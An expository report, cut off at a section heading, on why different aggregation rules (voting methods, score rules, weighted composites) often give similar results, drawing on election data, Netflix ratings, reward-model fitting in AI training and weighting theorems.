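# Why the Choice of Aggregation Rule Often Makes Little Difference

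## Aggregation rules and four senses in which the choice may not matter

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns several inputs into one choice, ranking or score. The inputs may be ballots in an election, examiners' marks, experts' forecasts of next year's inflation, or people's judgements of what an AI system wrote. Social choice theory, the study of such rules, goes back to eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet argued over the right way to count votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* still describes that argument as unsettled. Much of the theory since then consists of examples and proofs in which reasonable rules conflict. Yet researchers who run several rules on the same real data often find that the result hardly depends on which one they use.

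*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) writes a rule as a function F that takes the individual judgements J₁, …, Jₙ and returns a collective judgement F(J₁, …, Jₙ). The full list of inputs is a profile; in an election, the profile is all the ballots. Under this definition, three voters choosing between two options, with ties allowed as an outcome, have 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules, by the counting formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. One of these rules copies a fixed voter and ignores the rest. Insensitivity to the rule, as this report uses the term, is only the claim that swapping one *reasonable* rule for another changes the result little on the profiles that people actually produce.

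### Rules for rankings

Suppose each voter ranks the options from best to worst. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining choice, and repeats until one option has a majority. The Borda count gives each option points for its place on each ballot, and the highest total wins. With three options, first place earns two points, second earns one, and last earns none. Condorcet proposed electing the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, now known as the Condorcet winner.

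Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates from first to last: 40 rank them A, B, C; 35 rank them C, B, A; and 25 rank them B, C, A. Plurality elects A, with 40 first places. Instant runoff removes B, whose 25 ballots go to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The Borda count elects B, with 125 points against 95 for C and 80 for A. B is also the Condorcet winner, beating A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. These ordinary rules therefore elect three different candidates from the same ballots.

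Now keep the three rankings and change only the sizes of the groups, to 30, 25 and 45. All four rules elect B.

| Rule | Order with groups of 40, 35, 25 | Order with groups of 30, 25, 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A, C, B | B, A, C |
| Instant runoff | C, A, B | B, A, C |
| Borda count | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Head-to-head majorities | B, C, A | B, C, A |

The rules differ in which parts of the ballot they use. Plurality uses only first places. Instant runoff uses a lower place only after every candidate ranked above it has been eliminated. Borda and the head-to-head votes use the whole ranking. In the first electorate, B is widely acceptable but has few first places, so the result depends heavily on which part of the ballot a rule uses. In the second, B has the most first places and nobody ranks B last, so every part of the ballot supports B. Whether the rules agree therefore depends as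 much on the profile as on the rules themselves. How often real ballots resemble either electorate is an empirical question.

A Condorcet winner may not exist. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a profile of 23 voters in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Following Condorcet then requires a further rule to break the cycle. On those ballots Borda puts C first, instant runoff puts A first, and ranked pairs, which here drops the narrowest of the three majorities, puts B first.

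### Rules for scores

The inputs are often numbers, and the obvious rule is then the mean, or a weighted mean if some inputs should count for more. When the inputs are several measures of one thing, such as a university's teaching, research and facilities, their weighted sum is called a composite. Other rules take the median, the product or the minimum of the inputs.

Let three judges score two options between 0 and 1. Option X gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1; option Y gets 0.6 from everyone.

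| Rule | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.633 | 0.6 | X |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.6 | X |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.216 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.6 | Y |

X wins by a small margin under the mean. Under a weighted mean, Y wins once the third judge's weight passes three eighths, slightly more than the equal share of one third. X wins by a wide margin under the median, because the third judge's low score has no effect on it. The mean and median can also produce different winners. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example with five voters grading three candidates, one candidate has the highest mean, another has the highest median, and the third wins the head-to-head votes.

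If the scores are utilities, which measure how well off each person is under an outcome, then a formula that combines them into one score for the outcome is a social welfare function. Three are common throughout the literature: the utilitarian (sum or mean), the Nash (product) and the egalitarian (minimum). Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, regards the Nash function as a sensible compromise between the other two.

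Score rules require more information than ranking rules do. Plurality, instant runoff, Borda and head-to-head votes use only the order in which each voter ranks the options, so they need no common scale between voters. The median requires values that can be ordered from low to high. The mean requires a scale on which differences are meaningful. In Dietrich and List's example of earthquake severity, if the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale were arbitrary, an average of experts' estimates would mean nothing apart from the scale chosen.

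With several judges, one judge's 0.6 may not mean the same as another's, and this affects each rule differently. Doubling all of the third judge's scores switches the mean from X to Y, because the sum depends on the size of each judge's unit. The product's choice stays the same, since the product doubles for both options. Adding 1 to the third judge's scores instead leaves the mean's choice at X but switches the minimum to X as well, because the minimum depends on comparing levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the same general pattern for welfare, where a sum requires comparable units and a minimum requires comparable levels. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) explain that, for two people, utilitarianism only requires knowing whether one gains more than the other loses, not which of them is better off. The product needs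 positive scores and a meaningful zero. Adding 2 to every score in the example makes the product choose X too, by 17.66 to 17.58.

So changing the scale can reverse the result, just as changing the rule can. A study that finds the rule unimportant has usually fixed the scale beforehand, so its finding may not hold on another scale.

### Same choice, same ranking, same accuracy, same treatment

"It makes no difference which rule you use" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

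The simplest sense is *same choice*, where both rules pick the same winner. *Same ranking* is a stronger claim, that both rules put all the options in the same order. In the electorate with groups of 30, 25 and 45, all four rules pick the same winner but don't all give the same ranking. Plurality and instant runoff place A second, while Borda and the head-to-head votes place C second. This difference hardly matters if the voters are electing a president, but it changes who is on a shortlist of two.

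*Same accuracy* applies only where there is a right answer that does not depend on the procedure, so that any rule can be judged by how close it comes. The standard example is Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess an ox's weight. As Dietrich and List retell it, about 800 people entered, and the median guess was 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. Two equally accurate rules may still disagree often. If each is wrong on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and they are never wrong on the same one, they give opposite answers to 60.

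Two rules can also agree in most cases and still lead an analyst to different conclusions. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) compares two ways of turning the numerical forecasts of a council of AI advisers into one prediction of direction: taking the sign of the mean forecast, or taking the direction that most of the advisers predict. Excluding ties, the two rules gave the same prediction in 88% of 901 cases. They can differ because a few large forecasts can outweigh many small ones in a mean. All 108 disagreements fell in the group of outcomes where the advisers were less united, and in that group the mean was right 44% of the time and the most common direction 54%. Under the mean, forecasts on which the advisers largely agreed were nine percentage points more accurate than the others, which makes agreement look like a sign of reliability. Under the most common direction, the gap was about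 minus one point, with an interval that easily includes zero.

*Same treatment* concerns how much each person's input counts and who gains or loses from the result. It can fail even when two rules make the same choice. In the electorate where everyone's favourite rule elects B, a rule that copies the ballot of one particular B supporter also elects B, but any changes the other 99 voters made to their ballots would have no effect. Social choice theorists exclude such rules by requiring anonymity, which means that the result must stay the same if voters swap ballots.

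Two outcomes with the same total utility can also treat people differently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes two possible responses from a language model. One gives every person a utility of 2; the other gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, so a utilitarian could pick either. The Nash product is higher for the first response, since if we pair each person in one half with someone in the other, each pair contributes 2 × 2 rather than 3 × 1. A comparison of rules that reported only average satisfaction would show no difference here, even though half the people get less from the second response than from the first.

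### Why training on human judgements needs a rule

Developers train a reward model on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. In the usual procedure, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, people see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developers fit the reward model to these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The most common version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that a person prefers response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Each response to a prompt gets one score. If people share a standard and make only random slips in applying it, fitting the scores is ordinary statistical estimation. If they want different things, fitting one score per response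 resolves their conflict in some way, so the fitting procedure is an aggregation rule even if nobody chose it as one.

The rule is known, at least in an idealised case. Halpern and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, and a reward model free to give each response any score, the fitted scores rank the responses exactly as the Borda count does. If A, B and C in the first election were three responses, and all pairs appeared equally often, the 100 voters would prefer B to A 60% of the time and B to C 65% of the time, an average of 62.5%. The averages for C and A would be 47.5% and 40%. These three averages are the Borda totals of 125, 95 and 80 divided by 200, so the reward model would put B first, even though A has the most first places. Many developers instead reduce each pair to its majority preference before fitting. This is a different rule, which ranks responses by the number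 of head-to-head contests they win, but it gives the same order on these ballots.

### Three views of the agreement

There are three broad positions on why such swaps so often change little, and on how much comfort to take from it.

One sense is that the rule seldom matters. The evidence for this comes mainly from real ballots. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* compares Condorcet, Borda and plurality on four elections of the American Psychological Association. *The robust beauty of APA presidential elections* extends the comparison to seven rules and thirteen elections, and finds that the rules often agree on both the winner and the full order.

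Others hold that the choice of rule matters in the cases where people most need one. On this view, rules may rarely produce different results, but the differences are concentrated in those close and divided cases, and impossibility theorems such as Kenneth Arrow's show that no design removes the conflict entirely.

The remaining view is that rules often agree because their inputs share the same content or the same errors, so any sensible rule would return much the same answer, right or wrong. Kohli (2026) puts this most bluntly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, writing about panels of language models that vote on the correct label for a text: "The bottleneck is correlated judges, not the aggregation algorithm".

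These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they tend to be about different senses of "matter". The election studies concern choices and rankings, and Kohli's result concerns accuracy. Someone could accept both and still think the rule matters a good deal for how people are treated.

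## Real elections: why most voting rules pick the same winner

The best evidence that the rule seldom matters comes from recounting ballots from real elections under other rules. In *An empirical evaluation of six voting procedures*, Felsenthal, Maoz and Rapoport (1993) did this for 37 elections held by British trade unions, professional associations and non-profit organisations. They compared two versions of plurality, approval voting (each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the most approvals win), the Borda count, instant runoff, and the single transferable vote, which adapts instant runoff to several seats. Judged on seven criteria from social choice theory, one version of plurality did worse than the other five procedures. They found no significant difference among those five, although with only 37 elections they could easily have missed a modest one.

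Later collections are far larger. The mathematicians McCune and McCune worked out who would have won over 200 American ranked-ballot elections under seven methods: plurality, plurality with a runoff, instant runoff, Condorcet, two versions of the Borda count, and Bucklin voting, which adds in second choices, then third choices, until someone has a majority. They concluded that the method matters less often than much of the theory suggests. In 2024–25 a team from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analysed about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections, roughly half of them political. Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* lists 567 political elections from America, 327 from Australia and 1,128 from Scotland. Instant runoff and Condorcet methods sometimes elected different candidates, but they agreed "an overwhelming amount of the time", and the team concluded that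 choosing between them makes little practical difference.

These American studies are not fully independent of one another. As far as McCune and McCune know, no complete ballot data survive from American ranked-choice elections before 1997, so everyone who studies these elections uses largely the same ballots.

In *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, Calia, Conigliari and colleagues recounted 521 single-winner elections under plurality, instant runoff, Borda, Condorcet and Baldwin's method, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score. They report agreement rates for each pair of rules, and all five chose the same winner in 85.4% of the elections. The rate was 88.1% for the 452 political elections, which implies only about 68% for the other 69, mostly from trade unions.

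| Pair of rules | Same winner, 452 political elections | Same winner, 69 union and similar elections |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet and instant runoff | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Borda and Condorcet | 95.6% | 89.4% |
| Borda and instant runoff | 95.1% | 84.1% |
| Instant runoff and plurality | 93.1% | 79.7% |
| Condorcet and plurality | 92.7% | 81.8% |
| Borda and plurality | 91.4% | 76.8% |

The Condorcet rows exclude the few elections without a Condorcet winner. Condorcet and instant runoff agree equally often in both groups. Every other pair agrees less often in the union elections, by 6 to 15 percentage points, so a single overall agreement rate depends as much on the sample of elections as on the rules.

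*An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, by Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, uses the largest dataset, which was built from film ratings that Netflix had released for a prediction contest. Three films counted as an election if at least 350 users had given them three different ratings, and those users counted as the voters. This produced about 14 million elections with three films and 11 million with four. The study compared each rule with Copeland's, which orders options by head-to-head wins minus losses and so always puts a Condorcet winner first. Agreement with Copeland's order, measured by rank correlation, was about 98% for Borda and for a repeated form of instant runoff. For plurality it was about 92% with three films and 87% with four.

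### Why plurality and approval stand apart

Some pairs of rules disagree far more than others. *What difference does a voting rule make?* (Song 2023) compared pairs of rules on ranked ballots from 115 American local elections and on 1,022 sets of answers from the Politbarometer, a long-running German opinion survey. Depending on the pair, the two rules chose different winners in 0.39% to 24.41% of cases.

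The closest pair was minimax and STAR. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. STAR takes the two candidates with the highest total scores and elects the one more voters prefer. Both rules therefore settle the result by head-to-head comparison.

Plurality and approval disagreed most often, in nearly a quarter of cases. Both discard most of a ranking, but plurality keeps only the voter's favourite, while approval keeps every candidate the voter approves and treats them equally. In the earlier example of 100 voters, 40 rank A, B, C, another 35 rank C, B, A, and 25 rank B, C, A. If everyone approves their top two, B has 100 approvals, C has 60 and A has 40, which exactly reverses the plurality order. If everyone approves only their favourite, approval gives the same result as plurality. The rate of disagreement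 therefore depends on how many candidates voters approve, which a ranking does not record, so whoever converts the rankings into approvals has to decide it.

The Netflix elections show a similar pattern. When each voter approved two of three films, approval voting matched Copeland's order about 90% of the time, and this rose to 96% when each voter approved two of four.

Approval voting differs from plurality but is close to the other rules. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* uses a statistical model to infer voters' rankings from their approvals in ten elections that professional bodies ran under approval voting. The model fitted seven of them. In all seven, approval would have chosen the Borda winner, and there was strong evidence that it would also have chosen the Condorcet winner where one existed. Plurality is the exception here, as it is in the British, Netflix and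 American data. This is a large exception in practice, because plurality is the second most used rule for national elections worldwide, according to Song's *Three Empirical Analyses of Voting* (2022).

### Most rules find the Condorcet winner

The remaining rules tend to agree because nearly every real election has a Condorcet winner, and most rules usually elect that candidate. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in nearly 2,000 elections and over 20,000 internet polls while testing a new voting rule. Every Australian election they examined had one, and the rates were also high in the other elections, but not in the polls.

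| Ballots | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| American elections (Todd and Volić) | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish elections (Todd and Volić) | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Political and union elections (Calia and colleagues) | 521 | 99.0% |
| American local elections (Song) | 115 | 100% |
| German surveys (Song) | 1,022 | 99.9% |
| Internet polls (Todd and Volić) | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Cycles at the top are rare, and researchers have identified only a few in American elections. McCune and McCune found one in the 2021 Minneapolis City Council election in Ward 2. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) documents another. Cycles further down the order are somewhat more common and do not affect who wins. Two New York City council primaries in 2021 had a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the losers. In the four-film Netflix elections, at most about 0.11% of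 any sample had a cycle through all four films, and under 0.4% had a cycle of any kind. Hansen, in *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, likewise found that few seven-candidate elections built from Yahoo users' ratings of musicians lacked a single Condorcet winner.

When there is a Condorcet winner, two rules that each elect that candidate 95% of the time must agree at least 90% of the time, because at least one of them misses in at most 10% of cases. Mattei and colleagues put the rate at about 95% for plurality, Borda and repeated instant runoff. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) reports that instant runoff almost always elects the Condorcet winner in American elections.

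Instant runoff elects the Condorcet winner a little less often when Scottish elections are included. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation on Ranked-Choice Electoral Outcomes* (2023) covers 1,171 elections, nearly all of them American or Scottish. Thirteen had no Condorcet winner. In 52 of the others (4.5%), the Condorcet winner lost under instant runoff no matter how many rankings on each ballot were counted. Treating the Scottish elections as single-winner contests is partly hypothetical, because Scottish councils fill several seats at once and parties often field several candidates.

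### What happens without a Condorcet winner

If this explanation is right, agreement should drop sharply on profiles that have no Condorcet winner. Political ballots supply too few such profiles to check this. Boehmer and Schaar (2023) supply many more in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, because they define "election" very broadly. Most of their 7,582 elections have no human voters. A voter may be a media outlet's ranking of college football teams, one day's Spotify chart, an indicator of the quality of life in cities, or a stage of the Tour de France, which ranks the riders by time. To compare twelve such datasets, they drew 500 elections from each, all with 15 candidates and 30 votes.

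Of these elections, 86% had a Condorcet winner. Instant runoff elected that candidate in 94% of them, and plurality and Borda each did so in 88%. Agreement between pairs of rules ranged from 74% of elections (Borda and plurality) to 96% (instant runoff and plurality with a runoff). In elections without a Condorcet winner, agreement was 27 to 48 percentage points lower for every pair except instant runoff and plurality with a runoff, which still agreed in 82%. The rules fell into two groups whose members often agreed with each other: Borda and Copeland, which use the whole ballot, and the three rules that rely on first places. Boehmer and Schaar conclude that the supposed consensus among voting rules holds mainly where a Condorcet winner exists or where voters greatly outnumber candidates.

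Voting rules often pick different winners in the city rankings. Here the voters are twelve indicators, such as access to health care and pollution, which conflict because big cities tend to have both plenty of hospitals and dirty air. Only 37% of the elections had a Condorcet winner. When there was one, plurality elected it 46% of the time and instant runoff 60%. Almost no pair of cities had the same order under every indicator. By contrast, in successive weekly rankings of professional fighters, 89% of pairs had the same order throughout. This is unsurprising, because each week's ranking starts from the one before.

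Some of the low figures reflect the design, since a head-to-head contest with 30 votes can easily end in a tie. In 28% of the city elections, a city lost to no other but tied with at least one. But in another 35%, every city lost to at least one other.

The rules also agreed less on the full ranking than on the winner. Averaged over all the elections, only Borda, Copeland and Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, produced rankings that had correlations above 0.5 with one another. Earlier studies reported much higher correlations, but they had fewer candidates and many more voters. Plurality in particular has trouble ranking 15 candidates from 30 first-place votes, because many candidates get one vote or none.

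### Why real ballots have Condorcet winners

Voters often share a rough sense of quality. Mattei and colleagues give the example that most people rate *The Godfather* above *Mega Shark vs. Crocosaurus*. In the elections Boehmer and Schaar studied, two voters' top eight candidates had about six in common on average, compared with about four expected by chance. Voters agreed less about which candidates belonged in the middle.

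In a large electorate, a mild shared leaning is enough to make the result of a head-to-head vote nearly certain. If each of 1,000 voters independently has a 55% chance of preferring A to B, A wins about 99.9% of the time. With only 30 voters, A wins outright less than two thirds of the time. If one option has such an edge over every rival, a large electorate will almost certainly have a Condorcet winner. This helps explain why elections with thousands of ballots have a Condorcet winner so much more often than Boehmer and Schaar's. But if the leanings themselves run in a circle, with A favored over B, B over C and C over A, a large electorate makes a cycle in the results nearly certain.

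Disagreement can also produce a Condorcet winner if it runs along a single line. Ballots are called single-peaked when the candidates can be ordered from left to right so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. If an odd number of voters are lined up in the order of their favourites, the middle voter's favourite, M, is the Condorcet winner. Against any candidate to the right of M, M has the support of the middle voter and everyone to that voter's left, who together form a majority. The same argument works for candidates to the left of M. *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that a Condorcet winner is guaranteed for single-peaked elections and for two other structured families.

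Strict single-peakedness cannot explain much. Fewer than 0.05% of the three-film Netflix elections were single-peaked, and only 1.3% of Boehmer and Schaar's were. Boehmer and Schaar also cite work on two sets of Irish ballots from 2002, each with nine candidates, where making the profile single-peaked would require deleting over 95% of the voters. But a voter can fail the strict test by swapping two minor candidates near the bottom of the ballot, and an election can have a Condorcet winner with much less order than the test requires. A central candidate seems to matter more than a single dimension. *Map of Elections* also generated artificial elections by scattering voters and candidates in a cube and having each voter rank the candidates by distance. In cubes of 3, 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, almost every election had a Condorcet winner. Most of the weakest winners under Copeland's rule came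 from elections generated on circles and spheres, where no candidate can stand in the middle.

Even when the candidates fall along a single line, the rules can disagree. The electorate with groups of 40, 35 and 25 is perfectly single-peaked, with B between A and C, but plurality elects A and instant runoff elects C. The line ensures that there is a Condorcet winner, but plurality and instant runoff elect that candidate only if enough voters rank the candidate first.

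In real elections, most voting rules usually pick the same winner because one candidate leads by a wide margin. A candidate whom more than half the voters rank first wins under plurality, instant runoff and every Condorcet method, regardless of the rest of the ballots. Borda can still elect someone else. If 60 voters rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A, then B beats A by 140 points to 120. But this requires a runner-up whom almost all voters rank highly, and in a lopsided race the favourite normally leads on points as well.

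### Random ballots behave differently

Much of the theory assumes none of this structure. In the impartial culture model, each voter independently draws a ranking, with all possible rankings equally likely. Three voters can then rank three candidates in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, of which 12, or 5.6%, produce cycles. The share rises to about 8.8% as the number of voters grows, and rises further with more candidates. Across Song's elections and surveys, one case out of 1,137, or about 0.09%, had no Condorcet winner. Song writes in the dissertation that real data contradict such models.

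Under impartial culture, both candidates in any head-to-head contest are equally likely to win, so adding voters never settles the order of the candidates, and the results can form a cycle. With enough voters, even a slight but consistent leaning in their preferences settles the order.

With many options and few voters, random ballots almost always produce cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, because a language model can give many different responses to one prompt. They prove that when at least three people rank n responses, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. A cycle among minor responses wouldn't affect the choice of winner, but Condorcet winners also become rare. Under impartial culture with m people, the probability that one exists shrinks roughly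 like n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three people this is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses about halves the chance. With many people it approaches 1/n. Liu and colleagues extend these results to models in which some rankings are more likely than others, provided that the weights stay within fixed bounds.

The theorem is consistent with the election data because it fixes the number of people and lets the number of options grow, whereas a typical election has a handful of candidates and thousands of voters. *Map of Elections* shows what happens under the theorem's conditions: only one of its impartial-culture elections had a Condorcet winner. Someone who asks three people to rank a hundred responses should therefore not count on the 99% in the election tables. How far the chance falls depends on how much those people's judgements have in common, which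 the theorem takes as an assumption. Even with few options, voting rules could disagree more often than they have in recorded elections. *How Likely Are Two Voting Rules Different?* proves that in the worst case the chance of drastically different results from two common rules does not vanish.

### Three objections to the election evidence

Voters filled in these ballots under one rule and might have voted differently under another. Calia and colleagues, for example, count each voter's first choice as a plurality vote, but acknowledge that people may choose differently when they have only one vote. Many of the ballots are also incomplete. Across 430 elections, an average of 41.8% of voters ranked a single candidate and only 26.4% filled in the whole ballot. If everyone ranks one candidate, all the rules pick the same winner. Calia and colleagues suspect that fuller ballots would bring more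 disagreement, but have no proof.

Social pressure can have a similar effect. Baseball writers' names and ballots become public when they vote for annual awards. All the methods agreed in 72 of 77 sets of these ballots, and Calia and colleagues attribute this mainly to writers conforming to a consensus.

The Netflix data address part of this objection. Users had no election to win and some reason to be honest, since accurate ratings brought them better recommendations. Every vote was also a complete ranking, and the rules still agreed. But Mattei and colleagues note that they kept only users who had rated all the films differently, which favoured films that people could easily tell apart. Survey evidence is mixed. Song's German surveys nearly always had a Condorcet winner, whereas Darmann and Klamler (2023), in *Does the rule matter?*, conclude from a survey on the 2019 parliamentary election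 in Styria, Austria, that the rule would affect the outcome, assuming that people answered sincerely.

Parties, primaries and nomination rules also thin out the candidates, so by election day the field is small and often has an obvious favourite. The internet polls and the city rankings, the two datasets in which Condorcet winners were much rarer, had no such screening. They differ from public elections in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Since screening is a normal part of politics, one can fairly argue that the high rates of agreement do describe politics, but that is no reason to expect the same rates when nobody has screened the options.

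The strongest objection concerns close races. Calia and colleagues measured closeness by the gap between the two highest Borda scores. Baldwin's method and instant runoff disagreed in 25 of 430 elections, and with few exceptions those 25 were among the closest. Some of the agreement comes from uncompetitive elections, such as Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which Joe Biden won after his last rival, Bernie Sanders, had withdrawn. An average over all elections therefore understates how often the choice of rule changes the winner of a competitive race.

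Disagreements between voting rules vary in importance. In the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election, James Bray won under plurality, instant runoff and head-to-head voting, but a rival led on Borda points by 39,518 to 39,424. Bray beat that rival head-to-head by only 51% to 49%. The two were so close that the choice of rule did little more than break a tie, and either result would have been easy to defend.

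Voting rules picked different winners in the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Kurt Wright had 2,953 first places, Bob Kiss 2,586 and Andy Montroll 2,063. Plurality would have elected Wright, while instant runoff eliminated Montroll and elected Kiss. But Montroll beat Kiss by 54% to 46% and Wright by 56% to 44% head-to-head, and he had the highest Borda score. The four rules therefore gave three winners, as in the 40–35–25 electorate. The race was close in first places, but Montroll's head-to-head leads were clear. Burlington's voters repealed instant runoff the following year.

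Tideman (2023), in *Choosing among the Variety of proposed Voting Reforms*, argues that cases like this matter more than their frequency suggests. When instant runoff fails to elect the Condorcet winner, it usually elects someone distinctly further from the centre instead of a centrist, so the voters get a different kind of politician. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) provides evidence partly against this view. Earlier comparisons assumed ideal voters arranged along a single dimension. When voters' behaviour is modelled more realistically, using a large American election survey, Condorcet methods choose less moderate candidates on average than those comparisons implied, and their advantage over instant runoff shrinks considerably.

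## Weighted scores and forecasts: why the weights change little

The evidence from elections comes from counting cases, but for weighted sums we can use algebra to predict when two sets of weights will produce nearly the same composite score.

Suppose two analysts rank universities on four measures, each standardised (rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one). One analyst gives the first measure a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The other analyst gives the last measure a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. To keep the algebra simple, assume that every pair of measures has the same correlation, ρ.

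Write the two sets of weights as w and v, each summing to 1, so that the composites are Σwᵢxᵢ and Σvᵢxᵢ. Their covariance has one term for every product wᵢvⱼ. Where i and j are the same measure, the product multiplies a variance of 1; otherwise it multiplies ρ. All the products together sum to 1, and those with i = j sum to w·v = Σwᵢvᵢ. The covariance is therefore w·v + ρ(1 − w·v), which equals (1 − ρ)w·v + ρ. The variance of each composite follows in the same way, with |w|² = Σwᵢ² or |v|² = Σvᵢ² in place of w·v. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

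correlation = [(1 − ρ)w·v + ρ] / √{[(1 − ρ)|w|² + ρ][(1 − ρ)|v|² + ρ]}

For these two analysts, w·v is 0.16, and |w|² and |v|² are both 0.52.

| Correlation between measures (ρ) | Correlation between composites | Pairs of universities in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 78% |
| 0 | 0.31 | 60% |
| −0.2 | −0.02 | 49% |

The last column assumes normally distributed scores. Two composites with correlation r then put a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of all pairs in the same order.

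When ρ is positive, one can split each measure into a part that all four share, g, and a part of its own, eᵢ, so that xᵢ = √ρ·g + √(1 − ρ)·eᵢ. Because the weights sum to 1, every composite contains exactly √ρ·g, and the choice of weights affects only the mix of the separate parts. At ρ = 0.8, the shared part makes up 88% of the variance of either analyst's composite. At ρ = 0, there is no shared part, and the analysts are largely measuring different things.

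When two measures are negatively correlated, universities that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, so the weights determine which universities rank higher. Some negative correlations only reflect the direction of a scale. For example, a lower number of students per teacher is better, so reversing that scale removes the conflict. The conflict between hospitals and clean air in the city rankings would remain even if higher were better on every scale.

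### Typical weights and extreme weights

Composites become more alike as the number of measures grows, provided that no single measure gets much weight. In the formula, w·v, |w|² and |v|² then all shrink towards zero, leaving ρ divided by ρ, which is 1. Samuel Wilks proved a general result of this kind in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938). Wainer summarises it in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) by saying that, with enough measures, virtually any weighting gives the same prediction. The measures must all point in the right direction and correlate positively with one another.

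Ree, Carretta and Earles apply the theorem to hiring and similar decisions in *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998). They argue that an employer who ranks applicants by a composite score and hires from the top down need not worry about the weights, because changing them leaves the ranking almost constant. If the scores under two sets of weights correlate at 0.92, about one pair of applicants in eight still changes order, and at 0.99 about one in 22 does. Most of these pairs have similar scores, so the employer loses little by a swap, though an applicant just below the cut-off may lose a job.

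Extreme weights behave differently. If one analyst weights k measures equally and another puts all the weight on one, the correlation between their composites is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which falls towards √ρ as k grows. In a 1975 study of equal weights, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth found that this kind of worst case gets worse with more measures, which seems to contradict Wilks. The table below shows both patterns for ρ = 0.5, giving each composite's correlation with the equally weighted one. The "uneven" weights have a standard deviation of 0.58 times their mean, like a large set of weights spread evenly between zero and some maximum.

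| Number of measures | Uneven weights | All the weight on one measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 0.968 | 0.791 |
| 10 | 0.985 | 0.742 |
| 50 | 0.997 | 0.714 |

*Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting* (Rozeboom, 1979) gives a formula that explains both columns. Let c be the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and let α be the standard index of a test's internal consistency, here equal to kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). The squared correlation between the weighted and the equally weighted composite is then 1/(1 + c²(1 − α)). Adding measures brings α closer to 1, so the two composites converge if c stays the same. But if one measure gets all the weight, c² equals k − 1, which grows with every measure added and more than offsets the rise in α. Wilks's theorem therefore applies to weights that stay spread out as measures are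 added, not to the increasingly lopsided weights of the worst case.

The formula is exact when all the correlations are equal. For real measures, Rozeboom offers it as an approximation that uses their average correlation. With 20 measures and c² below 0.5, it gives a squared correlation above 0.92 if the average correlation is 0.2, and above 0.96 if the average is 0.4.

The approximation fails when the measures form clusters. Take ten measures of teaching and ten of research, where measures of the same kind correlate at 0.6 and measures of different kinds at 0.1. The average correlation is 0.34 and α is 0.91, which most test designers would consider very good. If every pair correlated at 0.34, the average teaching score and the average research score would correlate at 0.84. They actually correlate at 0.16, and adding more measures of the same two kinds would hardly raise that figure. Rozeboom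 checks for this by comparing the first two principal components, the two strongest independent patterns in the data. Here the second is 73% as strong as the first, so an analyst can change the composite a great deal by shifting weight between teaching and research, but very little by shifting it between two measures of teaching.

### How much accuracy equal weights lose

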